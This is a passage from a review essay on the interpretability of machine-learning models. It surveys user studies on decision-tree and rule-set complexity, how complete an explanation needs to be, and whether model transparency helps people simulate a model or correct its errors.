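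Piltaver and colleagues admit that the finding is unsurprising, since five questions take longer to read than one. Question depth is also a count, and it measures nearly the same thing as the operation counts that Slack and colleagues used for trees. The survey is therefore consistent with the view that more steps make simulation harder, but it conflicts with developers' usual practice of penalizing trees for their total size.

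### Two ways to score a tree

If question depth matters most, a score for a whole tree should depend on how deep its leaves are. Piltaver and colleagues proposed two such scores. Both use a weight *w* for each leaf, which can be 1 for every leaf or reflect how often people will need that leaf.

- c₁ = the sum, over all leaves, of *w* × the depth of the leaf
- c₂ = the sum, over all leaves, of *w* × the total number of possible answers to the questions on the way to the leaf

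For the animal tree with every weight at 1, c₁ is 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 26. Every question has two possible answers, so c₂ is twice that, or 52. If each weight is instead the share of animals that reach the leaf, c₁ is the average number of questions needed to classify one of the 101 animals, which is (41 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 13 × 3 + 27 × 5) / 101, or about 2.5.

If mammals and reptiles swapped places in the same tree, a person would have to answer five questions to identify a mammal. The tree would still have seven leaves and an unweighted c₁ of 26, but the weighted c₁ would rise from 2.5 to 4.0 because the most common class would be at the bottom. Piltaver and colleagues recommend that a tree handle the most common and most important cases near the top and leave the rare ones for deeper leaves.

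Giving each question more answers lowers c₁ much more than it lowers the second score. The researchers made a version of the tree with three answers per question, for example by asking at the start whether an animal gives milk, has feathers or has neither. This version also has seven leaves, but they are closer to the top, so c₁ drops from 26 to 15. With four answers per question, it drops to 11. The second score falls only from 52 to 45 and 44, because the person has fewer questions to answer but more options to read in each.

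Across the 11 trees, people's average rating correlated more strongly with c₂ (0.90) than with c₁ (0.74), and the correlation rose to 0.94 when the researchers weighted c₂ by the share of animals. The number of leaves correlated with the ratings even more strongly, at 0.97. People who rate a tree have no particular question to answer, so they have no path to follow and must judge all of it. The new scores are useful mainly for choosing between trees of equal size. The researchers checked them only against ratings, and nobody in the survey classified animals in the proportions that the weights assume.

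### Display and wording

In the side-by-side comparisons, people could rate one tree as slightly more (1), more (2) or much more (3) comprehensible than the other. The largest preference was for a diagram over the same tree in plain text, at 2.31 on average. The preference for a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 was smaller, at 1.92. People also preferred meaningful names to meaningless ones such as "Attribute 12" (1.54), and a diagram with colours and pie charts to a simpler one (1.1).

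The left-to-right order of the branches mattered less. The researchers drew the same tree twice, once with shorter branches on the left and longer ones on the right, and once with the branches in random order. Almost half of the people saw no difference, 42 percent preferred the ordered version and fewer than 10 percent preferred the random one. The comparison between two trees with the same number of leaves but depths of 2 and 4 was almost even, at 0.15.

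These are opinions about trees, and people's ratings can be a poor guide to their performance. The researchers also acknowledge that working with the coloured diagrams throughout the survey probably biased respondents towards that style. The validate task provides better evidence on wording, because people took longer and made more mistakes when a statement contained a negation. Piltaver and colleagues report that negating a statement had a greater effect than adding a level of question depth, more leaves or more answers per question. Replacing "is not airborne" with a positive condition would probably save readers time without changing the size of the tree.

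### Six experiments with alien diets and medicines

The survey covered trees whose parts all work in the same way. Rules can combine their parts in more varied ways, and Lage and colleagues tested several of these in decision sets. They wrote the sets by hand instead of training them so they could change one kind of complexity at a time.

They ran each experiment in two invented domains. In the recipe domain, a system recommended food to aliens based on circumstances such as whether it was a weekend. In the clinical domain, it recommended medicines based on symptoms. The rules had the same logic in both domains, but mistakes in the clinical domain could be fatal rather than merely unpleasant. Every question involved a new alien, and a dictionary on the screen listed which foods counted as grains or which drugs were antibiotics.

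Participants answered three kinds of questions, always with the decision set in view. In forward simulation, they chose a food or medicine that the system would recommend for the alien. In verification, they saw a recommendation and checked whether it agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they also saw one of the alien's circumstances or symptoms replaced by another and said whether this changed the recommendation's correctness.

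The researchers ran six experiments, testing three kinds of complexity in each of two domains. For each experiment, they recruited a different group of 150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 900 in total, and paid each person $3 for about 19 minutes. Participants stayed in the analysis only if they answered all three questions correctly in one of two practice rounds. Fewer than half did, and the researchers also dropped six people who had spent more than five minutes on a single question. The results come from the remaining 367 people, between 52 and 70 in each experiment.

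### Seconds for each kind of complexity

For each experiment, Lage and colleagues used a regression to estimate how many more seconds people took for each added unit of complexity, averaged over the three tasks. The last column of the table below multiplies these estimates by the difference between the lowest and highest levels of complexity. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the clinical domain and the second is for the recipe domain.

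| What the researchers varied | Levels | Seconds per unit | Seconds from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the decision set | 2, 5, 10 | 1.2 / 1.0 | 9 / 8 |
| Terms in each output | 2, 5 | 2.4 / 1.6 | 7 / 5 |
| Cognitive chunks | 1, 3, 5 | 6.0 / 5.9 | 24 / 24 |
| Repetitions of the alien's conditions | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.9 / 0.9 | 6 / 3 |

Adding one chunk (a combination of conditions such as "sneezing, or yawning when it is cold") added as much to people's response time as adding five or six lines. Repetition had the smallest effect, which was not statistically significant in either domain. Developers often design decision sets to minimize overlap between rules, which amounts to penalizing repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest that developers should put more effort into controlling length and into how they introduce new concepts.

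The ranking depends partly on the design. Seconds per line are hard to compare with seconds per concept, and the researchers chose the range for each. The rules also made chunks harder to skip than lines. According to Lage and colleagues in their technical report, participants needed every chunk in a set to reach the right answer, so each added chunk added work. In the experiments on length, each input appeared three times whether the set had two lines or ten, so a longer set gave people more to scan but no more places where their alien's conditions appeared.

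This fits what the tree survey found. In both studies, parts that people could skip made the task only a little harder, while parts on the path to the answer made it much harder. Because people could skip some parts, the experiments do not measure how chunks and lines compare when people need both equally. The researchers also wrote only one decision set for each combination of levels and reused it for the three tasks with the words shuffled, so a quirk in any one set could have affected the estimates.

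The kind of question mattered about as much as the rules did. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer. Lage and colleagues suspect that people answered both kinds of question by first simulating the system's output and then doing an extra step.

### Naming a concept slowed people down

Lage and colleagues also varied whether each chunk had a name. Here is a small decision set, in the style of the recipe domain, with one named chunk:

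- "Restless" means sneezing, or yawning when it is cold.
- Restless on a weekend: fruit or grains.
- Restless in the morning: dairy.
- Laughing: spices and vegetables.

And here are the same rules with the chunk left unnamed:

- Sneezing, or yawning when it is cold, and on a weekend: fruit or grains.
- Sneezing, or yawning when it is cold, and in the morning: dairy.
- Laughing: spices and vegetables.

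Both sets of rules have the same logic, so they give the same answer for every alien. People answered faster when the chunks had no names, by an average of 13.0 seconds in the clinical domain and 7.9 in the recipe domain. The researchers had expected the named version to be faster, because people could remember one concept instead of several conditions. The difference in speed is the study's cleanest evidence that structure matters apart from content.

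If an alien is sneezing on a weekend evening, a person using the named version finds "sneezing" in the definition, learns that the alien is restless, then searches the rules for "restless" and picks the line that mentions the weekend. With the unnamed version, they search only once, for "sneezing", and pick the line that mentions the weekend. That line is longer, but they can stop reading the bracketed condition as soon as they see that the alien meets it.

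Lage and colleagues similarly suggest that named concepts may make a set harder to scan, or that people may prefer to work out the answer from one long line instead of two short ones. They think highlighting the relevant conditions might remove the disadvantage. The extra lines explain only part of the delay. Sets with named concepts had three more lines on average, which at roughly one second per line would add about three seconds, but the researchers measured a delay of 8 to 13 seconds.

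The names also had little chance to be useful. Each one appeared only twice after its definition, so it saved little text. If a three-condition chunk appeared ten times, writing it out each time would take 30 conditions, while naming it would take 13 items, including the definition. Each question also came with a new alien and newly shuffled terms, so participants never became familiar with a name. Unlike a familiar chunk such as "CIA", each new name was one more thing to look up. In an earlier study by Ute Schmid and colleagues, which Lage and colleagues cite, intermediate concepts that people recognized sometimes sped up simulation. Lage and colleagues propose testing whether naming still slows people down when the concept is familiar or appears more often.

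The result also limits how far developers can apply Feldman's finding that his participants learned compressible concepts more easily. Naming a repeated part of a rule compresses the rule, but a person with the rules in front of them can look them up instead of learning them. The compressed version can make that slower, because they may have to find the right line and then search again for what the name means.

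### Why accuracy barely moved

None of the four kinds of complexity in the table had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, and neither did naming the chunks. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer on harder sets instead of making more mistakes. The practice questions had also screened out the people most likely to make mistakes.

Timing only the correct answers separated the two measures further. When one participant answers a set with five chunks correctly in 60 seconds and another gives up and guesses wrong after 20, only the 60 seconds count toward the average. If the people who would have needed longest on the hardest sets got them wrong, the averages understate how much those sets slowed people down.

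The accuracy measure could detect differences. In the experiments on length and repetition, participants were significantly less accurate on counterfactual questions than on forward simulation in both domains, and in the experiments on chunks they were significantly less accurate in one domain. In the clinical experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for forward simulation. So the task affected accuracy even among careful, selected participants, while the complexity of the rules mostly affected their speed.

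Output length may also have affected accuracy. Each additional output term lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 13 percent in the clinical domain and 11 percent in the recipe domain. Neither effect was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests (p = 0.011 and 0.077), but both went in the same direction, and a larger study might well find a real effect. Lage and colleagues expect that whatever affected people's speed would also affect their accuracy if they had a time limit.

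### A disagreement between the paper's text and its table

Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines and the number of output terms significantly affected response time only in the recipe domain. But in their table of results, both effects are significant only in the clinical domain, with p below 0.0001 for each. The recipe p-values of 0.003 and 0.038 look significant on their own, but correcting for the table's 66 tests requires a p-value below about 0.0008. The researchers evidently used this cut-off, because applying it to the table gives 21 factors that are significant in at least one domain, the same total they report.

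The paper's other statements about a single domain conflict with the table in the same way. For example, according to the text, people rated unnamed chunks as easier only in the recipe domain, but in the table this effect is significant only in the clinical domain. Most likely someone swapped the two domains in either the text or the table. The technical report contains the same conflict. This doesn't affect the overall conclusion, because extra lines and terms slowed people down in both domains. But it matters to anyone citing the study as evidence that length is more of a problem in medicine than in product recommendations, or the reverse.

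### The 2018 version

An earlier round of these experiments gave a different ranking. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, almost the same team as for the 2019 paper, used the same two alien domains and three kinds of complexity but asked only verification questions. They recruited 600 people and analysed data from 452 of them.

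Narayanan and colleagues concluded that adding lines increased response time the most. Each line added 3.8 seconds in the recipe domain and 3.3 in the clinical one, about three times as much as in 2019. Going from two lines to ten therefore added about 30 seconds in the recipe domain and 26 in the clinical one, while going from one chunk to five added about 34 and 18. Over the tested range, lines had the larger effect in the clinical domain and a slightly smaller one in the recipe domain. In both domains, a single chunk added more time than a single line.

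People were again faster with unnamed chunks in this round, by 15 seconds in the recipe domain and 12 in the clinical one. At the 2018 time per line, the three extra lines on average would account for 10 or 11 of those seconds, though the researchers thought the difference was more than the extra lines could explain. The 2019 results are better evidence that names themselves slow people down, because extra lines added little time in that study while naming still added a lot.

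Accuracy varied slightly more in the 2018 study. It fell as sets grew longer, and this drop was significant in the clinical domain. In that domain, accuracy also rose as the number of chunks increased. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully, while others lead to more mistakes.

The later paper does not explain why adding a line affected people so much less than in the earlier study. One possible reason is that the 2019 estimates average over forward simulation and counterfactual questions as well as verification. Another is that the 2019 study controlled how often each input appeared, while Narayanan and colleagues do not describe doing so when they added lines. Their longer sets may therefore have contained more lines that mentioned the alien's conditions and that people had to stop and check. If that is the reason,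 a line's effect depends on whether the reader has to work through it or can skip it, but a regularizer that limits the number of lines penalizes both kinds equally.

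## The case that an explanation can be too short

Cutting lines from a rule set or terms from an explanation gives people less to work through, but it may also remove information they need. Some researchers therefore argue that explanations stop helping below a certain length, and that people who read a very short one understand the model less well.

The argument is that an explanation may be too short in two ways. It may leave out part of what the model does, so people misunderstand the model. Or the model may be so small that even a complete explanation gives people too little to find it useful or believe it.

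The lender's eight-feature model rejects its applicant. If the explanation covers only income and missed payments, the applicant can do the sum easily but will wrongly expect approval. If the lender really used only those two features, applicants could predict every decision, but someone who owes 22,000 dollars might not believe that a lender would ignore debts. So omissions from an explanation should lead to wrong predictions, while a model that seems too simple to people may still be the easiest one to simulate.

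### A music recommender explained in four ways

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) is the main study of omission. It separates two properties of an explanation that designers can change independently. Soundness is how truthfully each part of the explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. Describing a complicated calculation as a few simple rules reduces soundness, while accurately describing only part of the calculation reduces completeness.

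Their system recommended songs in two stages. Each participant named five artists for an imagined playlist. The system searched the listening habits of about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm, found the 15 whose tastes matched best and picked 20 more artists those users played. Then 100 decision trees each predicted whether the participant would like a song by those artists, using features such as loudness, tempo and energy. The playlist contained the eight songs that the most trees predicted the participant would like.

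The researchers printed the explanations on paper in four versions. All participants received a list of the features the system could use, and the versions differed as follows:

| Version | Why this song | Similar listeners shown | Confidence score | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Four of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
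| Sound but incomplete | Four of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Simplified but complete | A tree with one question | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Kulesza and colleagues saw the one-question tree as similar to what commercial services offer, such as a film recommendation that mentions only the genre.

Seventeen people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, took part. Five received the medium version and four received each of the others. Participants listened to their playlist, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it. The researchers counted correct and incorrect statements in these answers and in a final questionnaire, subtracted the incorrect from the correct, and put the result on a scale from 0 to 10.

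### What the listeners understood

Kulesza and colleagues expected the fullest explanation, which was both sound and complete, to overload people and the medium one to offer the best balance. Instead, participants who received the fullest explanation got three of the four highest scores, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The group with the sound but incomplete explanation also did badly, while the group with the simplified but complete one had the second-highest average. Because the two weakest groups both had less complete explanations, the researchers concluded that completeness matters more than soundness.

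The details mostly fit this conclusion. On average, the eight people with complete explanations made 5.5 mentions of features the system used and 4.6 of features it didn't use. The other nine averaged 4.3 and 6.3. In the questionnaire, only participants with the sound and complete version correctly described how the system picked songs. But not every addition helped. Only two people mentioned the confidence score, once each.

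With groups this small, chance could account for some of the pattern. If the explanations had made no difference, some group would still have taken at least three of the top four places about 12 percent of the time. The scoring may also have favoured the fuller explanations, because people who have read more about a system can say more correct things about it. No group received an explanation that was both simplified and incomplete, as a truly short explanation would be.

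Even the fullest version showed only four of the 100 trees, so nobody could have used it to predict whether the system would recommend a given song. The scores measure how well people could describe the system, but a person can know that a recommender compares listeners with similar tastes without knowing which song it will pick next.

### Oversimplification and trust

Three of the four participants who saw the one-question trees gave the lowest trust ratings in the study. One participant kept seeing loudness given as the reason for a song and could not understand why the system didn't use energy "or, like, anything else". These participants correctly suspected that the explanation was inaccurate. They also rated it as incomplete, although it covered as much of the system as any other version. Across the study, ratings of accuracy and completeness differed by only 1.5 points on a 21-point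 scale. People seem to have formed one general impression of an explanation, so a single implausible part lowered their opinion of the rest.

Yet the same group thought the explanations were worth the effort. Their ratings of benefit minus cost were more than three times as favourable as those of the medium group and the sound but incomplete group. Kulesza and colleagues therefore advise designers to simplify each part of an explanation but still cover the whole system when users won't pay attention to a full one. They also write in their abstract that people found very unsound explanations more mentally demanding. That is hard to reconcile with these ratings, which counted mental demand as a cost.

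### What people assume when an explanation is silent

People who read an incomplete explanation may fill in the rest themselves. Every participant in the music study at some point assumed that the system used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had the complete list of features. One person had read the list several times and still asked whether the system took lyrics into account.

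In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested directly for this kind of guessing in a larger online experiment with 200 participants. They explained a logistic regression or a decision tree in four ways: with its architecture, a picture of its decision boundary, scores for each feature's importance, or a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the output. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it contained and another about something it left open.

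Participants recognized what an explanation contained more easily than what it left unspecified. They understood the importance scores and the pictures best, but they also drew the largest number of unsupported conclusions from them, and those who drew such conclusions were overconfident. They found the architecture and the counterfactuals harder to understand but drew fewer unsupported conclusions from them.

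A true counterfactual can mislead, as the loan model illustrates. Suppose the lender tells the rejected applicant that 9,000 dollars more income would have been enough. The applicant may conclude that income decides the outcome and debt hardly matters. But the model takes off 3 points for every thousand dollars of debt, so paying off 12,000 dollars would also have raised the score to 450.

This evidence supports the worry about omission, but it does not show that length is the cause. A counterfactual is about as short as an explanation can be, yet it misled people less than the importance scores did. The four explanations also differed in format and subject, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of leaving something out from the effect of a familiar-looking chart.

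### A tree with one question about mushrooms

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, give an example of a tree that may be too small to be useful. They wanted to explain neural networks with small decision trees that imitate them. To make this easier, they trained the networks with a regularizer that pushes most weights towards zero and pushes the remaining sets of weights to point in different directions. They then trained a tree on each network's predictions and measured its average path length, the average number of questions a person answers to reach a leaf.

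Schaaf and colleagues compared two decision trees for one of their datasets, which describes 8,124 mushrooms by 22 physical characteristics and labels them as edible or poisonous. The smaller tree has an average path length of 1, because it tests only whether the mushroom has no odour. The larger has an average path length of 6.1.

Anyone can simulate the one-question tree instantly, and it should beat the larger tree on every measure used in the experiments on size. But a person who studies it learns nothing about the other 21 characteristics. The larger tree shows which combinations of characteristics lead to a prediction, and which characteristics matter most, since the most important questions are near the top. Schaaf and colleagues concluded that it is hardly possible to learn anything meaningful about the whole model from a single question. They based this conclusion on looking at the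 trees, and they recommend user studies as the next step.

What the small tree hides depends on what the network does. The network behind it scored 0.88 on a standard measure of how well a model separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it made a fair number of mistakes. If it relied almost entirely on smell, the one-question tree described it well. Another test by the same researchers suggests that this is likely. For each of three strengths of the regularizer, they trained ten mushroom networks from different random starting points and drew a tree from each:

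| Average path length | Agreement between tree and network | Mushrooms that all ten trees classified alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 100% | 90% |
| 6.4 | 99% | 93% |
| 14 | 98% | 100% |

The shortest trees matched their networks almost perfectly, because the regularizer had simplified the networks as well. So a very short tree may accurately describe a network that has stopped using most of the information that distinguishes poisonous mushrooms. The last column shows another problem. With the strongest regularizer, the random starting point changed the tree's answer for one mushroom in ten.

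### Longer rules and plausibility

A rule can also be so short that people don't find it convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility, which people often conflate. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, meaning they are more accurate at forward simulation. It is more plausible if people are more likely to accept it as an explanation. A model that always predicts the most common class is perfectly comprehensible, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

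Algorithms that learn rules usually favour short ones, because a long rule may fit chance patterns in the training data. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that reason but doubt that short rules also convince people. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about rules that algorithms had learned in four domains. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two domains people weakly preferred longer ones.

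One possible reason people prefer longer rules is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a general one that includes it. For example, someone may find the rule "if an animal gives milk, it is a mammal" more convincing with "and has a backbone" added. Since every animal that gives milk has a backbone, the extra condition gives people one more thing to check without changing the answer. In other cases the extra condition rules out exceptions, and people are right to prefer the longer rule. Extra conditions can also make a rule less convincing, because a weak argument for a conclusion sometimes makes people believe it less.

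In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) discuss twenty cognitive biases and ways to counter them. They draw on results from psychology and call for experiments to test these results on machine-learning rules, so their review is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence about rule length.

Measuring a model only by its size also leaves out what its rules mean. Freitas (2014), a position paper on comprehensible models, criticizes using size as the only measure of interpretability. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite it along with work by Michael Pazzani, who found that experts are more willing to accept rules that respect monotonicity, meaning that a feature always pushes the output in the direction experts expect. The apartment model with eight features violates monotonicity, since its price rises with distance from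 the subway. Deleting that term would make the model smaller and more believable, but a developer who counted only features would see no difference between deleting it and deleting square footage.

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) is usually cited for the claim that people can find larger models easier to understand. The study asked students to compare decision trees and rule sets and choose the more understandable, then ranked the models from these choices. Trees ranked above rules. Lage and colleagues list the study among those in which larger models could be more interpretable, but its results on size were mixed. The students judged the more complex models less understandable on at least one of the two datasets, so the study supports larger models on at most one.

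### Preference and prediction

Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019), in *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, advise researchers to pick the measure that fits their claim. Most of the studies in favour of longer explanations measured opinions, and none of them measured simulation:

| Study | What people did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
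| Kulesza and colleagues | Said why the system had recommended each song | Understanding of the system, and trust |
| Xuan and colleagues | Judged statements about an explanation | Understanding of the explanation |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | Judged learned rules | Preference |
| Allahyari and Lavesson | Chose the more understandable of several models | Preference |
| Schaaf and colleagues | Nothing, as there were no participants | The researchers' own impression |

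People's preference for longer rules therefore does not conflict with the apartment experiments, in which people predicted the smaller model more accurately. A person can find a rule with five conditions more convincing than a rule with two and still make more mistakes when applying the longer rule.

The music study is more relevant to simulation, because people who misunderstand a system will probably mispredict it. But the researchers didn't test this. In the closest test, from *A Sim2Real Approach*, more faithful explanations never helped people predict the output better than sparse ones did. A direct test would keep one model fixed, show people explanations that cover two, four or all eight of its features, and measure simulation error. The result would depend on which terms the explanations left out as well as how many, because the three largest terms alone give the loan applicant's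 exact score.

### When extra detail helps

Those who favour short explanations reply that extra detail helps only people who can use it. People who saw all eight weights of the apartment model predicted its output slightly worse than people who saw none. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bell and colleagues in which people found black-box models just as explainable as transparent ones, possibly because the transparent models gave them too much information. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), longer decision sets made people slower and less satisfied in experiments by Narayanan and colleagues. This is the opposite of the weak preference for longer rules, but people in Narayanan's experiments had to work through the rules before giving an opinion.

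The music study also supports the reply. The two groups that saw four real trees for every song expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 times in the other groups. They also looked at the overview of the whole process about half as often as people with the one-question tree. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the trees took up most of their attention. One participant with the sound but incomplete version said at the end that she was still trying to understand the sheet of trees. Details about one stage of a system may therefore distract people from parts of an explanation that they would find more useful.

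This suggests that designers should choose what to add more carefully, and perhaps let people ask for it. Kulesza and colleagues propose layered explanations, where a person first sees the reasons for one recommendation and can then open the general account. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one covers what the other leaves out. The lender could do this by giving the applicant both the counterfactual about income and the points for each feature.

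Both proposals depend on people opening or reading the extra part. In the music study, half of the participants who referred to the overview correctly described how the system made its recommendations, a higher share than for any other sheet. But participants referred to the overview far less often than to the sheet about the song they were listening to.

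## The case that easy simulation does not help people catch errors

Simulation tests mark an answer correct when it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong. On one view, simulation accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well people use a model, which means following its predictions when they are better than one's own and overriding them when they are badly wrong.

People who can simulate a model might still be better at catching its errors. In ordinary use they can see the model's prediction, so they gain little from being able to work it out, but knowing how the model reached it might show them where it goes wrong. Someone who knows the apartment model adds $350,000 per bathroom has good reason to doubt its price for a tiny apartment with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected transparency to help in this way, but most of their results went in the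 opposite direction.

### Following the model on ordinary apartments

The researchers measured how closely people followed the model by deviation, the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the sale price a participant estimated after seeing it. On the ten ordinary test apartments, people did best by following the model. The researchers' listed sale prices imply that its rounded predictions were wrong by about $165,000 on average. Participants who had a model were wrong by $232,000 to $248,000, and those without one by $331,000.

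People with the transparent two-feature model deviated by $155,000 and people with the eight-feature black box by $151,000, a difference that chance could easily produce (t = 0.67, p = 0.5). The researchers had predicted that the first group would deviate less. The repeat with prices divided by ten also found no significant difference (p = 0.63). The difference in the first experiment has a standard error of roughly $7,000, so the small transparent model is unlikely to have reduced deviation by much more than $10,000.

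People given the transparent two-feature model said they were more confident in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The difference was smaller in the repeat experiment and no longer statistically significant, and people's behavior did not reflect it in either experiment.

### Weight of advice

Deviation has a weakness as a measure of how much people follow a model, because someone whose own guess was already close to the prediction will score well without having followed anything. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore also used weight of advice, a measure from research on how people respond to recommendations. It compares how far a person moved with how far they would have had to move to match the model:

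weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction, m is the prediction and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Suppose the model predicts $1.7 million. One person first guesses $1.3 million and then changes it to $1.6 million, so their weight of advice is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Another guesses $1.6 million and doesn't change it, so their weight of advice is 0. Both have a deviation of $100,000 from the model's prediction. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the prediction, and the researchers left those cases out. It also doesn't account for direction, so a person who moved away from the prediction, from $1.3 million to $1.1 million, would score 0.5.

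The researchers recruited 1,000 new people and analysed data from 999. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve test apartments before seeing any model, then went through them again with the model's predictions and revised their estimates. They did not simulate the model. A fifth group saw the same screen as the eight-feature black-box group, except that the predictions came from a "Human Expert".

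| Group | Deviation, first experiment | Deviation, third experiment | Weight of advice, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, two features | $155,000 | $123,000 | 0.64 |
| Transparent, eight features | $164,000 | $125,000 | 0.64 |
| Black box, two features | $144,000 | $142,000 | 0.55 |
| Black box, eight features | $151,000 | $131,000 | 0.60 |
| "Human Expert" | | $127,000 | 0.61 |

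The planned comparison again showed no significant difference. Weight of advice was 0.64 with the transparent two-feature model and 0.60 with the eight-feature black box (p = 0.21). People also followed the supposed human expert about as closely as the identical black box.

However, this comparison changes transparency and the number of features at the same time, so it can hide an effect of either one. The full statistical tables show an effect of transparency alone in the third experiment. People who could see the model's weights relied more on its advice (measured by weight of advice, p = 0.001) and deviated from it by about $12,000 less (p = 0.04). But in the first experiment, people who could see the weights deviated by about $12,000 more (p = 0.02). Transparency therefore had a small effect on how closely people followed the model, and the direction of the effect depended on the procedure.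 The number of features had no significant effect on deviation or weight of advice for the ordinary apartments in either experiment.

### Two apartments with too many bathrooms

The researchers used the last two test apartments to check whether people notice when the model is badly wrong. Each had one bedroom and an unusually high number of bathrooms. These apartments always came last because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

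The weight of $350,000 per bathroom makes the predictions for both apartments too high. In most homes an extra bathroom probably comes with a larger and better apartment, and the weight reflects that. But a linear model adds the same amount for every bathroom, even one that leaves too little space for other rooms. The two-feature model would predict $816,000 for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bathroom and $1,516,000 for one of the same size with three.

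| Apartment | Bathrooms × $350,000 | Square feet × $1,000 | Constant | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bedroom, two bathrooms, 750 sq ft | $700,000 | $750,000 | −$260,000 | $1,190,000 |
| One bedroom, three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1,050,000 | $726,000 | −$260,000 | $1,516,000 |

The two-bathroom apartment was real and sold for $649,000, so the model overpriced it by $541,000. The eight-feature model overpriced it by about $451,000. It has a weight for bedrooms, but like the first model it adds up each feature separately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note in their preprint that it doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

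The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment because no real one led both models to the same large mistake. It has no sale price, and they say only that they are confident the models overprice it. Sale prices of the real apartments support this claim. The model's prediction is about $2,090 per square foot, while the most expensive of the 22 real apartments in the experiments sold for about $1,650.

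People with a two-feature model were in a good position to catch these mistakes because they could see the number of bedrooms, which the model did not use. Decision researchers call this the broken leg problem. A model may predict very well who will go to the cinema in a given week, but anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person.

### Transparency made correction worse

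Participants with any kind of model priced both unusual apartments higher than participants without one did. On the two-bathroom apartment, where the true price is known, people with a model were more accurate than the model but less accurate than people working alone, even though having a model helped people on ten ordinary apartments.

People who could see the weights corrected the model less on the three-bathroom apartment. These are the average estimates, with the two-feature and eight-feature groups of each kind shown together:

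| | Model's prediction | Two transparent groups | Two black-box groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York prices | $1.5 million | $1.48 million and $1.38 million | $1.36 million and $1.25 million |
| Prices divided by ten | about $150,000 | $146,000 and $136,000 | $132,000 and $122,000 |

Transparency had a statistically significant effect on deviation in both experiments (p = 0.003 in the first, p < 0.001 in the repeat). The researchers had not predicted a direction before the first experiment, but before the repeat they registered a prediction that transparency would make correction worse. The second result therefore deserves more weight.

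In the first experiment, the black-box groups stayed slightly closer to the model than the transparent groups did on the ordinary apartments, where following it was wise, and moved further from it on the three-bathroom apartment. They were better at telling the two situations apart, which a general distrust of black boxes would not explain.

For the two-bathroom apartment, the transparent and black-box groups did not differ significantly in deviation in either experiment, yet people who could see the weights made significantly less accurate estimates in both (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008). The likely reason is that deviation ignores direction, so raising an inflated price counts as a correction just as lowering it does. With a prediction of $1.2 million, estimates of $1.0 million and $1.4 million have the same deviation, but the first is $351,000 above the sale price and the second $751,000 above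 it.

The same problem affects the three-bathroom apartment. In the first experiment, the average estimates of the transparent and black-box groups differed by about $125,000. Judging from the statistical tables, their average deviations differed by only about $37,000, so deviation probably understated how much transparency hurt.

### The number of features

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the number of features did not strongly affect people's ability to correct the model, and they dropped the eight-feature model from their last experiment. Their results give this conclusion mixed support. For the three-bathroom apartment, the effect of the number of features on deviation was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.29), borderline in the repeat (p = 0.045) and clear in the third experiment (p = 0.001). There, deviation differed by about $43,000 between the two model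 sizes, slightly more than it had between transparent and black-box models in the first experiment.

The two-bathroom apartment can't show whether model size affects correction, because the two models predicted different prices for it, $1.2 million and $1.1 million after rounding. So the evidence that seeing the weights makes people worse at correcting a model's errors is much stronger than the evidence that size does or doesn't matter. This is the reverse of the simulation results, where going from two visible weights to eight doubled people's error.

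A group's average simulation performance also fails to predict how well the group catches mistakes. Seeing the model's weights made simulation easier with two features and harder with eight, but both of these groups ended up closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than either black-box group. If simulation ability determined whether people catch errors, the two groups that saw the weights should have differed from each other. They did not clearly differ in either experiment.

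### Information overload and anchoring

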